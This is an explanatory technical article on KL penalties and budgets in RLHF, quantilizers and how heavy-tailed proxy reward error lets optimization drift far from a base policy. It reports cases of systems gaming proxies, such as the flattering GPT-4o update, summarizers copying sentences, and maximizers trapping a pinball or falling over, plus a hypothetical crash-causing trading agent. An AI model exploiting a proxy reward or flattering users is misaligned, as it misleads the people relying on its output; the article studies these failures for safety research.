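# What a KL budget guarantees about an optimized policy, and why heavy-tailed proxy error defeats it

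## Base policies, proxy rewards and KL budgets

A KL budget limits how far training may move an AI system's behavior from a starting point that its developers already trust. It is named after the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another, which Solomon Kullback and Richard Leibler introduced in 1951. Developers seldom have an exact measure of what they want, so they optimize a substitute score. They limit how far behavior can move because a high score may no longer mean a good result when the behavior is far from what is familiar.

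In machine learning, a policy is a rule that assigns a probability to each possible output or action. The base policy, Q, is the policy before optimization, and the optimized policy, P, is the result of optimizing Q for higher scores. For a language model, an output y is a whole response to a prompt, and Q(y) is the probability that the base model writes exactly that response.

### Proxy rewards and their errors

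The usual setting is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which turns people's judgments of a model's outputs into a training score. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes how OpenAI used RLHF to build InstructGPT from the language model GPT-3. About 40 contractors first wrote examples of good responses, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate these examples. The contractors then ranked four to nine responses to each prompt, and the researchers used the rankings for some 33,000 prompts to train a second network, the reward model. This network takes a prompt and a response and returns one number. The difference between the numbers for two responses to the same prompt represents the log-odds that a labeler would prefer the first to the second. Finally, proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement-learning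 algorithm, adjusted the imitation-trained model so that its responses scored higher, while a KL penalty kept it close to its starting point. The imitation-trained model is the base policy, the finished model is the optimized policy, and the reward model's number is the proxy reward, U.

What the developers actually want from a response is its true utility, V. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, write the proxy as

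U = V + X

where X is the error. The equation assumes nothing by itself, since X is simply whatever remains after subtracting V from U. Assumptions enter with claims about how often X is large and whether it rises and falls with V. A constant error would do no harm, because adding the same number to every score leaves every comparison as it was. (Ouyang and colleagues used this freedom to set the average score of the human-written demonstrations to zero.) The error that matters is the part that differs from one output to another.

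Some such error is always present. InstructGPT's labelers agreed on about 73% of comparisons, so no single ranking could satisfy them all. When Ouyang and colleagues trained reward models on four groups of labelers and tested them on a fifth, the models predicted the new group's preferences 69.6% of the time, against 72.4% for the labelers they were trained on. These figures show how noisy the evidence about V is, but they do not measure X directly, because a reward model can miss many individual choices and still rank responses well on average. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* adds two sources of error: the network may be unable to fit the preferences it is trained on, and it may fit chance patterns in a limited sample.

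More data would reduce the noise but not remove a bias that the labelers share. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) trained models to summarize news articles and Reddit posts. Labelers preferred the models' summaries to human-written ones 84% of the time for news and 96% of the time for Reddit. The models had mostly learned to copy whole sentences from the source, and the researchers suspected that labelers were checking for copying as a quick test of accuracy. A commercial example is the GPT-4o update that OpenAI released in April 2025 and withdrew three days later. The updated model endorsed nearly anything users told it, although the training run had looked good on the company's metrics, as Lambert recounts in *Lecture 9* of a course based on the textbook.

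### Measuring the distance between two policies

The density ratio P(y)/Q(y) is the factor by which optimization has raised or lowered the probability of an output. The KL divergence is the average of the logarithm of this ratio over outputs that the optimized policy produces:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(y) log( P(y) / Q(y) )

KL divergence computed with natural logarithms is measured in nats, and one nat corresponds to a factor of e, about 2.72. The divergence is zero when the two policies are identical and positive otherwise, and it has no general upper limit.

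A policy with two outcomes is small enough to work out by hand. Suppose that responses are either flattering or plain, that the base policy flatters in 1% of its responses, and that the optimized policy does so in 10%. The density ratio is 0.10/0.01 = 10 for flattering responses and 0.90/0.99 = 0.909 for plain ones. If nothing changes within each kind, the divergence is

0.10 × ln 10 + 0.90 × ln 0.909 = 0.230 − 0.086 = 0.144 nats

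Flattery has become ten times as common, but the KL divergence is about a seventh of a nat. It is small because the ratio of 10 enters only through its logarithm, 2.3, which is weighted by the tenth of the optimized policy's responses that contain flattery.

The order of the two policies matters. Exchanging P and Q in the same example gives 0.071 nats. In the order that RLHF uses, the divergence is infinite if P gives any probability to an output that Q never produces. Dropping outputs that Q does produce adds much less divergence. If P drops outputs that hold half of Q's probability and doubles the probability of the rest, the divergence is only ln 2, or 0.69 nats.

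Summing over every possible response is infeasible, so training software estimates the divergence from samples. In the procedure in Lambert's textbook, the model in training writes many responses, and the software computes each one's log-probability under both models and averages the differences. A response's log-probability is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, the word fragments that a language model writes one at a time. A divergence in nats is therefore hard to interpret without knowing whether it is per token or per episode.

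### Budgets, penalties and exponential tilting

Write E_P for an average over outputs of P, and E_Q for an average over outputs of Q. A KL budget sets a ceiling D, and training looks for the policy with the highest E_P[U] among those with KL(P‖Q) ≤ D. A KL penalty sets a price β, and training maximizes

E_P[U] − β KL(P‖Q)

With a KL penalty of β = 0.1, one extra unit of proxy reward offsets the penalty on up to 10 nats of divergence, and unlike a KL budget, the penalty sets no limit on the total. Multiplying every proxy score by ten doesn't change which policy is best within a budget, but it makes a fixed penalty ten times weaker relative to the reward.

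Ziegler and colleagues used both a fixed β and a target divergence. For summaries, they fixed β at 0.1 for news and 0.03 for Reddit. For two tasks of continuing a story in a given style, they set a target of 6 nats for vivid description and 10 nats for positive sentiment. They used targets because training runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different divergences, which made them hard to compare. A controller raised β when the measured divergence was above the target and lowered it when it was below, by at most 2% per update. This does not enforce a strict ceiling, so any guarantee has to use the divergence that the policy actually reached.

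According to Lambert, a KL term relative to a fixed reference model is still the most common restraint in RLHF as of 2026. But Lambert notes in *Lecture 10* of the course that developers of reasoning models often dropped it, and that recent training recipes for tool-using agents, including those for GLM-5 and Kimi K3, leave it out. Many of these systems learn from a program that checks answers, which is much less prone to over-optimization than a learned reward model.

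The penalized problem has an exact solution. Multiply each output's base probability by exp(U(y)/β), then divide by a constant so that the probabilities again add up to one:

P_β(y) = Q(y) exp(U(y)/β) / Z, where Z = E_Q[exp(U/β)]

This reweighting is called exponential tilting. To see why no other policy does better, take logarithms and solve for the reward, which gives U = β log(P_β/Q) + β log Z. Substituting this into the penalized objective for an arbitrary policy P gives

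E_P[U] − β KL(P‖Q) = β log Z − β KL(P‖P_β)

The first term on the right does not depend on P. The second is never positive, and is zero only when P equals P_β. In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) interpret the result as a Bayesian update, with Q as the prior and the exponentiated reward as the evidence. They also note that without the penalty, the best policy puts all its probability on whichever output scores highest.

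The tilted policy also solves the budget problem when D equals its divergence from Q. A policy with a higher average reward and no more divergence would score higher on the penalized objective, which is impossible because the tilted policy maximizes that objective. These results require Z to be finite.

In the flattery example, suppose the proxy gives flattering responses one point more than plain ones. A penalty of β = 0.417 makes exp(1/β) equal to 11, so tilting turns odds of 1 to 99 into 11 to 99, which is the example's move from 1% to 10%. Ziegler and colleagues' settings allowed much larger shifts. They scaled their reward models so that scores had a standard deviation of one on base-policy outputs, and at β = 0.1 the exact solution multiplies the relative odds of two responses whose scores differ by one by e^10, about 22,000. Training may not reach that solution. In a test with a known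 reward function, their policies still fell well short of the estimated optimum after two million sampled continuations, though longer training closed most of the gap.

The tilting factor depends only on U, so scoring one unit higher raises an output's probability by the same factor whether the increase comes from error or from the output being better.

### Rewriting an average under the base policy

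Let f be any quantity attached to outputs, such as a cost, a reward, or an indicator equal to 1 for a bad output and 0 otherwise. Then

E_P[f] = E_Q[f × P/Q]

because P(y) is the same thing as Q(y) multiplied by P(y)/Q(y). Mathematicians call this a change of measure, and it holds whenever Q gives some probability to everything that P can produce. For the indicator of flattery, the right-hand side is 0.01 × 10 = 0.10, the optimized policy's rate. Ziegler and colleagues relied on the same idea to estimate the best achievable reward without training anything: they sampled many continuations from the base policy and weighted each by exp(U/β). The method gave out at large divergences, where the continuations that dominate the weighted average are too rare for any affordable sample to contain.

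The identity expresses the behavior of P, a policy nobody has yet observed, in terms of Q, a policy developers can study. The only unknown is the density ratio, so a guarantee that carries over from Q to P must limit that ratio, either everywhere or on average. A quantilizer, an agent that samples from the top-scoring fraction q of the base policy's outputs, limits it everywhere, since no output's probability can rise by more than a factor of 1/q. A KL budget limits only the average of the ratio's logarithm under P. The logarithm of one million is 13.8, so if outputs with a ratio of one million make up a thousandth of what P produces, they add only about 0.014 nats to the KL divergence.

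Whether such a rare but hugely amplified output can dominate E_P[f] depends on how large f gets there.

### Light and heavy tails

The upper tail of a quantity X is the probability Pr(X > x) that it exceeds x, for large x. For a proxy reward or its error, this is the probability that a response from the base policy scores above x, so the tail depends on both the reward and the base policy.

Tails are usually classed as heavy or light by comparing them with exponential functions. *Rare-event Probability Estimation via Empirical Likelihood Maximization* (2013) defines a distribution's upper tail as light if the average of exp(tX) is finite for some positive t, in which case the tail falls at least as fast as some exponential. If the average is infinite for every positive t, the tail is heavy. Kwa and colleagues define a heavy tail using the tail probability, requiring that e^(tx) × Pr(X > x)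 grow without limit as x increases, for every t > 0.

The table shows how much difference this makes for four standard distributions. The first, a Gaussian, has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the other three have mean 1.

| Distribution | Pr(X > x), for x ≥ 0 | Probability of exceeding 20 | Upper tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | about exp(−x²/2) / (2.5x) for large x | 3 × 10⁻⁸⁹ | light |
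| Exponential | exp(−x) | 2 × 10⁻⁹ (1 in 485 million) | light |
| Stretched exponential | exp(−√(2x)) | 0.0018 (1 in 558) | heavy |
| Pareto, shifted to start at 0 | 1/(1 + x)² | 0.0023 (1 in 441) | heavy |

The tails of the first three distributions fall roughly like exp(−λx^τ), with λ positive, a form that Bladt and Yslas (2021) consider in *Heavy-tailed phase-type distributions*. The Gaussian has τ = 2 and the exponential τ = 1, and any τ between 0 and 1 gives a stretched exponential, whose tail is heavier than exponential. The Pareto distribution falls more slowly still, as a power of x. At 20 the two heavy tails in the table have about the same probability, but at 200 the stretched exponential's has dropped to 2 × 10⁻⁹ while the Pareto's is still 2.5 × 10⁻⁵. Some authors reserve the word "heavy" for distributions with infinite variance, like this Pareto. The exponential criterion is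 broader and includes the stretched exponential, whose mean and variance are finite.

This criterion also matters for tilting, because the average of exp(tX) is the constant Z when X is the proxy reward and t = 1/β. For a Gaussian reward, Z is finite at every β. For the exponential distribution in the table, it is finite only when β is greater than 1. For a heavy-tailed reward, it is infinite at every β, so the penalized problem has no best policy. This makes catastrophic Goodhart possible, in which the proxy reward rises without limit while true utility stays no better than under the base policy.

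Strictly speaking, a language model's rewards cannot have a heavy tail. A model with a limited context can write only finitely many responses, so its rewards are bounded, and any bounded quantity has a light tail. Kwa and colleagues therefore call a reward effectively heavy-tailed if it reaches sufficiently large values and a heavy-tailed distribution fits it well over its range.

A developer who has set a budget of D nats has two questions to answer. The first is how much more likely the optimized policy can make a bad outcome that the base policy produces at a known rate. The second is how far the expected cost, utility or proxy reward can move from its value under the base policy. In the first question, f is never larger than 1, while in the second it may have no useful upper limit.

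## The quantilizer's bound on expected cost

Limiting the density ratio resolves both questions. Jessica Taylor proposed the quantilizer, which obeys such a limit, in the 2016 workshop paper "Quantilizers: A Safer Alternative to Maximizers for Limited Optimization". If the base policy weights actions by how likely a person is to take them, the quantilizer falls between that person and a maximizer, according to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *New paper* (2015).

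### Proof of the bound

The quantilizer samples from the top-scoring fraction q of outputs, measured by their probability under the base policy. Sort the outputs from the highest proxy reward to the lowest, and go down the list until the outputs passed hold a total base probability of q. The quantilizer drops everything further down and divides the base probability of everything else by q, so that the probabilities again add up to one:

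P(y) = Q(y)/q above the cutoff, and P(y) = 0 below it

Outputs tied at the cutoff share the remaining probability in proportion to their base probabilities. Suppose q is 1%, the outputs above the cutoff hold 0.8% of the base policy's probability, and the tied outputs hold another 0.5%. The outputs above the cutoff then have a density ratio of 100. The tied outputs share the remaining 20% of the quantilizer's probability, which gives them a ratio of 40. No ratio exceeds 1/q, with or without ties.

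Now let c be any cost that is never negative. The proof takes two lines:

P(y) ≤ Q(y)/q for every output y

E_P[c] = Σ P(y) c(y) ≤ (1/q) Σ Q(y) c(y) = E_Q[c]/q

A 10% quantilizer therefore has at most 10 times the base policy's expected cost, and a 1% quantilizer at most 100 times.

The proof does not depend on what the cost is, so the developers need not know which outputs are costly or how bad the worst of them could be. The cost may have a heavy tail as long as its average under the base policy is finite. Suppose the cost has the Pareto distribution tabulated above, whose mean is 1, and the proxy is as misleading as possible, ranking the costliest outputs highest. A 1% quantilizer then draws only outputs that cost more than 9, and their average cost is 19, well below the limit of 100.

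The expected cost reaches the bound only when all of the cost falls on outputs whose probability the quantilizer raises by the full factor of 1/q. If the cost is unrelated to the proxy reward, quantilizing does not change its average.

### Why no other policy does better

Taylor also proved that the quantilizer is optimal, in that no other policy has a higher expected proxy reward among those that keep expected cost to at most 1/q times its base level for every non-negative cost. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) restates the theorem and proves it.

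The first step is to show that any such policy must obey the ratio cap. If the cost is 1 for one output y and 0 for all others, the expected cost is P(y) under the new policy and Q(y) under the base policy, so the bound requires P(y) ≤ Q(y)/q. The same reasoning applies to every output. In particular, an output that the base policy never produces must also have zero probability under the new policy, since otherwise it could have an unlimited cost without raising the base policy's expected cost.

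When each output's probability is capped, the policy with the highest average score gives the top-scoring output its maximum probability, then the next, and so on until the probabilities add up to one. This happens when the chosen outputs hold a fraction q of the base policy's probability, and the resulting policy is the quantilizer. Any other policy within the cap must shift probability from these outputs to ones that score no higher, which cannot raise the average.

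Exponential tilting, which is optimal for a KL budget, gives a density ratio that keeps growing with the score, while the quantilizer's ratio stays at 1/q however high the score goes.

### Choosing q

Carey turns the cost bound into a guarantee about true utility. The hidden cost is the proxy's error, X = U − V, which is non-negative if the proxy never underrates an output. If the error averages at most k under the base policy, then

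E_P[V] ≥ E_P[U] − k/q

A smaller q raises the first term on the right but also raises the amount subtracted. For example, suppose k is 0.01 and the proxy reward follows the exponential distribution with mean 1, so that the top fraction q has an average score of 1 + ln(1/q).

| q | Expected proxy reward | Largest possible expected error | Guaranteed true utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% (the base policy) | 1.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |
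| 10% | 3.30 | 0.10 | 3.20 |
| 1% | 5.61 | 1.00 | 4.61 |
| 0.1% | 7.91 | 10.00 | −2.09 |

The guarantee in this example is best when q = k. A larger q lets in too many mediocre outputs, and a smaller one risks selecting mostly outputs whose high scores are errors. If k is 1 or more, no quantilizer has a better guarantee than the base policy. The cost bound holds even if k is unknown, but choosing q well requires an estimate of k.

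### A one-in-a-million disaster

MIRI gives the example of an AI system tasked with making money on the stock market, with no penalty for causing a crash. Suppose the proxy reward is profit, the base policy imitates human traders, and one in a million of its trading plans would cause a crash. If a crash plan is the most profitable of all, a maximizer always chooses it. A 1% quantilizer chooses a crash plan at most once in 10,000 times, because even if every crash plan is in the top 1%, they make up only one ten-thousandth of it.

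If a crash causes $1 billion in damage, the expected damage per plan is $1,000 under the base policy and at most $100,000 under the quantilizer. Whether $100,000 is acceptable depends on how much the plans earn. With one plan per day over a year of 250 trading days, the chance of a crash rises from 0.025% under the base policy to as much as 2.5% under the quantilizer. At q = one in a million, the upper bound on the probability of a crash is 1, so the guarantee no longer limits the chance of a crash.

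A common objection to agents that settle for a good-enough result is that they might achieve it by building a maximizer. The same arithmetic limits this risk for a quantilizer. If the base policy builds a maximizer in one in a million cases, a 1% quantilizer does so in at most one in 10,000.

These figures assume that the crash depends on one plan at a time. MIRI notes that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games, because density ratios multiply. An agent that quantilizes two independent decisions at q = 12.5% can make each choice up to 8 times as likely, and a particular pair of choices up to 64 times as likely. Over five days at q = 1%, the factor for a sequence of plans is 100 to the fifth power, or ten billion. If the total cost is the sum of the daily costs, its expectation still rises by at most a factor of 100. But some harms depend on the combination, as when a series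 of ordinary purchases corners a market. Quantilizing whole five-day sequences brings the factor back to 100, though the agent must then sample and rank them.

### What the premises leave open

A limit of a hundred times the base policy's expected cost is useful only if that cost is very small, which is hard to verify. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Infrafunctions and robust optimization* objects that estimating a supposedly safe agent's expected value means running it many times, and so sampling its most dangerous behavior. In the trading example, it would take about three million plans without a crash to show with 95% confidence that the crash rate is below one in a million. The base policy may also contain errors.

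The bound is guaranteed only when costs are non-negative, so benefits cannot be counted as offsetting harms. Suppose half of the base policy's outputs do 1,000 units of harm and the other half do 1,000 units of good, so the average cost is zero. If the proxy ranks the harmful half higher, a 50% quantilizer has an expected cost of 1,000, but the bound would give twice zero, which is zero. MIRI lists this among the known weaknesses of quantilizers, which do badly when ordinary actions tend to have either very high or very low expected utility.

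Carey shows that if an output can be better than its proxy score by at most b, the guaranteed true utility falls by a further b(1 − q)/q, which is 99b at q = 1%. Carey also shows that if there is no limit on how much better or worse an output can be than its score, only the base policy has any guarantee. If outputs can be far better than their scores but only slightly worse, either the base policy or the maximizer has the best guarantee, so quantilizing has no advantage.

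A developer can make the cost non-negative by defining it as only the harm an output does compared with doing nothing, ignoring any benefit. The bound then holds, but benefits no longer offset harms in the base policy's average cost, which may make 100 times that average too high to tolerate.

Another objection is that the worst case is too pessimistic. The optimality theorem assumes that the cost could fall on any output, including the one where it would do the most damage. Developers can usually rule out some of these possible costs, and a policy that has to guard against fewer of them can reach a higher proxy reward. *AISC team report: Soft optimization, Bayes and Goodhart* proposes a Bayesian alternative, in which the agent starts with beliefs about how the proxy relates to true utility and takes the action with the highest expected true utility given the observed proxy. But small mistakes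 in those beliefs, particularly about the distribution of the error, can substantially change which action it chooses. *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* adds that an agent that averages over many candidate utility functions may still do something terrible according to one of them if it brings a moderate gain according to many others. The quantilizer gives up some reward to avoid depending on such beliefs.

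The worst-case view also explains why a quantilizer picks at random. An agent with a single known utility function never gains by randomizing, because a mixture of options is never better than its best option. *Infrafunctions and robust optimization* points out that a more capable agent would then have a reason to remove its own randomness, but that this reason disappears if the agent judges each policy by its lowest score across a set of utility functions. Any single action might be the one with a large hidden cost, so spreading probability over many actions limits the expected loss. A commenter on the post asks whether guarding against the worst 10% of possibilities would work as well as guarding against the very worst.

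### Carey's experiments

If a model can produce many samples with little compute, a program can implement a quantilizer by drawing outputs from the base policy, scoring them and discarding those below the cutoff, much as in best-of-n sampling. It needs 1/q draws on average for each output it keeps, or 100 at q = 1%. LessWrong's topic page *Quantilization* describes the quantilizer as more a theoretical tool than a design someone could build, which is too strong for such a model. Training a network to behave like a quantilizer without drawing and discarding samples is harder, and an author replying to a reader in the newsletter of Forethought, a research organization, called it an open problem.

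To build each quantilizer, Carey ranked human demonstrations by proxy reward and trained a network to imitate only the top fraction. He compared the quantilizers with a network that imitated all the demonstrations and with a reinforcement-learning agent that maximized the proxy, using three simulated tasks.

- In Mountain Car, a car has to get out of a valley as quickly as possible, and the proxy rewarded being far to the right at each moment. The maximizer stayed on the right-hand hill and did not go to the finish line.
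- In Hopper, a simulated robot has to move forward without falling, and the proxy was the average forward lean of its ankle. The maximizer leaned forward and fell over.
- In Video Pinball, the proxy was the game's own score, and the true reward subtracted a penalty for the time the ball spent trapped between two bumpers, where it can bounce indefinitely. The maximizer trapped the ball.

The quantilizers, with q between 0.5 and 0.01, earned more true reward than the maximizer on all three tasks. In Hopper, only the 1% quantilizer did substantially better than plain imitation. In Mountain Car and Video Pinball, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation. The paper's abstract reports that quantilization outperformed the baselines, but this holds only for the maximizer baselines.

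The results also do not follow the theory closely. Only Video Pinball meets the theorem's condition, because its hidden penalty can lower the score but never raise it. Yet quantilization worked best in Hopper, where it had no guarantee. Carey points out that the trained networks only approximate a quantilizer and learn from a sample of the base policy's behavior. At 1%, that sample is only about 38 demonstrations for Hopper, 9 for Mountain Car and 4 for Video Pinball. In Video Pinball, lowering q did not consistently raise the proxy reward, so the networks had not learned to play like the high-scoring games they copied. The experiments give stronger evidence that imitating people avoids the maximizer's failures than that the choice of q controls the cost.

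### From a ratio cap to a KL budget

The quantilizer's KL divergence from the base policy follows directly from its definition. If no outputs tie at the cutoff, every output it can produce has a density ratio of exactly 1/q. The logarithm of the ratio is then the same for all of them, and its average is

KL(P‖Q) = log(1/q)

For q = 1%, the quantilizer's KL divergence is 4.6 nats, and ties can only lower it. More generally, capping a policy's density ratio at 1/q implies a KL budget of log(1/q), because KL divergence is the policy's average log density ratio, and an average cannot exceed the largest value in it.

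A KL budget does not imply a ratio cap. Take a trading policy that chooses a crash plan 1% of the time and otherwise behaves like the base policy. Its density ratio for crash plans is 10,000, and its divergence is

0.01 × ln 10,000 + 0.99 × ln 0.99 = 0.092 − 0.010 = 0.082 nats

This policy's KL divergence is less than a fiftieth of the quantilizer's 4.6 nats, but it can crash the market 100 times as often as the quantilizer can at most. Its expected damage is $10 million per plan, while the quantilizer's is at most $100,000. Capping the KL divergence at 4.6 nats still limits how often crashes can happen, but much more weakly than the ratio cap does.

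## How much a KL budget lets a rare bad outcome grow

With a KL budget of 4.6 nats, the trading policy can choose a crash plan up to 38% of the time, compared with at most 0.01% for the 1% quantilizer.

To derive such figures, we write E for the set of bad outputs, q₀ = Q(E) for its base rate, and p = P(E) for its probability after optimization.

### Reducing the problem to two outcomes

Only the total probability of the bad outputs matters here, so sort all outputs into two groups, bad and not bad, and ignore every other difference between them. The divergence between the two policies, seen this coarsely, is

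kl(p, q₀) = p log(p/q₀) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q₀))

The data-processing inequality, a standard result of information theory, states that summarizing the outputs of two policies can never increase the KL divergence between them. The idea is that someone who sees samples and has to guess which policy wrote them can't do better after throwing away part of each sample. It follows that

kl(p, q₀) ≤ KL(P‖Q) ≤ D

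With two groups, this is easy to check. The probability of a bad output under P is p times its share of P's bad outputs, and its probability under Q is q₀ times its share of Q's. The logarithm of its density ratio is therefore log(p/q₀) plus the logarithm of the ratio between the two shares. Doing the same for the other outputs and averaging under P gives

KL(P‖Q) = kl(p, q₀) + p × (divergence within the bad outputs) + (1 − p) × (divergence within the rest)

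The last two terms cannot be negative, which proves the inequality. Both are zero when optimization does not change the relative odds within each group. The 0.144 nats in the flattery example is therefore the smallest KL divergence at which any policy can raise flattery from 1% to 10%.

### The bound and the policy that reaches it

As p rises from q₀ to 1, kl(p, q₀) rises steadily from 0 to log(1/q₀). For any budget D below log(1/q₀), exactly one p in this range satisfies kl(p, q₀) = D, and no policy within the budget can make the event more likely than that. *Strengthened Information-theoretic Bounds on the Generalization Error* (Issa, Esposito and Gastpar, 2019) proves this and shows that no tighter bound is possible from q₀ and D alone. A policy reaches the bound by raising the event's probability to p and leaving all other relative odds unchanged, so that it uses the whole budget on the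 event.

There is no formula for this p, although a computer finds it instantly. A slightly weaker bound shows how the answer depends on the base rate. Separating the logarithms gives

kl(p, q₀) = p log(1/q₀) + (1 − p) log(1/(1 − q₀)) − H(p)

Here H(p) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability p. It is largest for a fair coin, where it equals log 2. The middle term is never negative, so dropping it and replacing H(p) with log 2 can only make the right-hand side smaller. That leaves p log(1/q₀) − log 2 ≤ D, or

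p ≤ (D + log 2) / log(1/q₀)

This proof comes from Feldman and Steinke (2017), in *Calibrating Noise to Variance in Adaptive Data Analysis*. Bassily, Moran and colleagues (2017) independently proved the same bound, measured in bits, in *Learners that Use Little Information*. They used it to show that a learning algorithm that takes little information from its training sample will perform about as well on new data as on that sample. Their work concerned learning, while Feldman and Steinke were studying how an analyst who keeps reusing one dataset may make a false discovery. In the reused-data setting, q₀ is the chance of the false discovery on fresh data, and the divergence measures how much the analysis depends on the data already seen. Feldman and Steinke note that an event with very low probability on fresh data has only "somewhat low probability" on reused data.

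The formula is almost exact when p is close to one half, because the entropy is then close to log 2. Bassily and colleagues use such a case, an event whose probability rises from 1/n to 1/2, to show that the bound is tight. The bound is loose for small budgets. At D = 0, when the two policies must be identical, it still allows a one-in-a-million event to reach a probability of 5%.

### An event with a base rate of one in a million

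The table gives the exact worst case when q₀ is one in a million, the simpler bound, and the highest rate possible under a quantilizer with the same KL divergence. A quantilizer with a divergence of D nats has q = e^(−D), so it can raise the event's probability by at most a factor of e^D.

| KL budget (nats) | Exact worst case | Simpler bound | Quantilizer with the same KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.2% | 5.7% | 1.1 in a million |
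| 1 | 9.5% | 12.3% | 2.7 in a million |
| 4.6 | 38% | 38% | 100 in a million |
| 10 | 76% | 77% | 22,000 in a million |
| 13.8 | 100% | above 100% | 100% |

The second row is easy to verify. At p = 0.0951, the density ratio for bad outputs is 95,100, whose logarithm is 11.46. The bad outputs contribute 0.0951 × 11.46 = 1.09 nats and the rest contribute −0.09, for a total of 1 nat.

Protection ends at 13.8 nats because that is the natural logarithm of one million. *Sensitivity Analysis for Rare Events based on Rényi Divergence* (2018) notes that restricting a distribution to an event with original probability q₀ produces a divergence of exactly log(1/q₀). A policy that produces only the one-in-a-million bad outputs, in their original proportions, therefore has a divergence of 13.8 nats. A quantilizer with q = one in a million may be that policy. At smaller budgets, the KL constraint is much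 looser than the quantilizer's. At 0.1 nats, the quantilizer can make the event 1.1 times as likely, while the KL budget lets it become nearly 12,000 times as likely.

With the budget fixed at 1 nat, the worst-case probability is 36% for an event with a base rate of one in 100, 16% for one in 10,000, 5.9% for one in a billion and 4.3% for one in a trillion. A quantilizer with the same KL divergence limits each of these events to 2.7 times its base rate. Russo (2026) proves in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* that under a fixed KL budget, the highest possible probability of an action with a small base rate q₀ shrinks only in proportion to 1/log(1/q₀). Squaring the base rate, for example from one in a million to one in a trillion, therefore roughly halves the worst case.

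Like a quantilizer, a KL budget therefore turns a base rate into a ceiling that no optimizer can exceed. But the quantilizer's ceiling falls in proportion to the base rate, while the KL ceiling falls only with its logarithm. If developers made crash plans a thousand times rarer in the base policy, the quantilizer's worst case would also become a thousand times smaller, but the worst case under a 1-nat budget would only fall from 9.5% to 5.9%. The one advantage of this weak dependence is that a poor estimate of the base rate changes the KL ceiling little. If crash plans are ten times as common as the developers believe, the worst case is 11.8% instead of 9.5%.

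### Do unlikely outcomes stay very unlikely?

Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) write in *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* that KL regularization ensures that very bad outcomes that are unlikely under the base policy "remain very unlikely". They reason that the penalty is high when the optimized policy often does something the base policy almost never does. But if the base policy produces a kind of output one time in a million, the penalty for always producing it is only 13.8 nats. At Ziegler and colleagues' targets of 6 and 10 nats, that kind of output could make up 48% and 76% of what the optimized policy writes.

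A KL budget guarantees that a rare outcome stays rare only if the outcome's base rate or the budget is extremely small. With a budget of 1 nat, an event's probability is sure to stay below 1% only if its base rate is below about 10⁻⁴⁶. To keep a one-in-a-million event below one in 10,000, as the 1% quantilizer does, the budget can be no more than 0.00036 nats, about 1/13,000 of the quantilizer's divergence.

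The statement is closer to the truth for a single long response, because any one long response has a tiny base probability. If that probability is e^(−300), a policy with a KL budget of 10 nats can raise it to at most 3.4%. But a disaster seldom depends on one exact wording, so the relevant base rate is the total probability of all the responses that would lead to it, which can be many orders of magnitude higher.

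According to Kwa and colleagues, the main purpose of the KL penalty is to keep the policy close to the outputs on which the reward model was trained, where the reward model's errors should be small. The bound shows that a KL budget doesn't guarantee this. If responses unlike anything in that training data make up one in a million of the base policy's responses, a policy within 10 nats of the base policy can still produce them three times out of four.

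A tighter budget also limits how much more likely good outcomes can become, because the inequality applies equally to them. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) uses it to calculate how far a language model has to move from its starting point to solve math problems it rarely gets right. Raising the success rate from α to η takes a divergence of at least kl(η, α). If the base policy solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, solving it half the time takes at least 2.8 nats on that problem. A budget of that size would also allow the probability of a one-in-a-million disaster to reach 24%.

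### Impossible events and common ones

An event with exactly zero probability under the base policy stays impossible under any finite KL budget, because a positive p with q₀ = 0 makes the divergence infinite. Cohen and colleagues give this as a reason to prefer KL divergence to total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to any event. But a language model normally gives every sequence of tokens a positive probability, so in practice the guarantee covers only outputs that software blocks outright.

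How much a rare bad outcome can grow also depends on the order of the two policies in the KL divergence. Trust region policy optimization (TRPO), the reinforcement-learning algorithm from which PPO developed, limits KL(Q‖P) instead of KL(P‖Q). Russo explains that this order penalizes a new policy for dropping actions that the old one took. It does little to stop the new policy from adding actions. Suppose a policy follows the base policy 37% of the time and otherwise does something the base policy never does. Then KL(Q‖P) is log(1/0.37), or about 1 nat, while KL(P‖Q) is infinite.

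For common events, the useful result is Pinsker's inequality:

|p − q₀| ≤ √(D/2)

The inequality follows from the shape of kl(p, q₀) as a function of p. The function and its first derivative are both zero at p = q₀, and its second derivative, 1/(p(1 − p)), is never less than 4. So kl(p, q₀) is at least 2(p − q₀)², and combining this with kl(p, q₀) ≤ D gives the inequality. *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit* (2021) states it as a limit on the largest change in the probability of any event, and Mroueh (2024) applies it to language models trained on a reward in *Information Theoretic Guarantees for Policy Alignment in Large Language Models*.

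By Pinsker's inequality, a KL budget of 0.02 nats keeps any event's probability from changing by more than 10 percentage points. With 0.1 nats, the limit is 22 points. That limit is nearly exact for an event that happens half the time under the base policy, whose probability can rise to 72.0% while the inequality allows 72.4%. It is far too loose for a one-in-a-million event, where it allows 22% but the exact worst case is 1.2%. At 2 nats the limit is 100 points, so the inequality no longer rules anything out.

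The 0.00036-nat budget that matches the 1% quantilizer on crashes also leaves a policy little room to improve. Pinsker's inequality implies that no behavior could become more than 1.3 percentage points more common.

### When the worst case happens

An optimizer reaches the worst case only if it uses its whole KL budget to make the bad event more likely. Exponential tilting does this if the proxy gives all bad outputs the same score and all other outputs the same lower score. Tilting then multiplies the odds of the event by a constant and leaves the proportions within each group unchanged, as the worst case requires. At β = 0.1, a score advantage of 1.16 points raises the probability of a one-in-a-million event to 9.5%.

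Real proxies reward many other things, and any KL the optimizer uses on those is no longer available to make the bad event more likely. If changes of style within the harmless outputs use 9.9 of 10 nats, the remaining 0.1 nats are still enough to raise the event's probability from one in a million to 1.2%.

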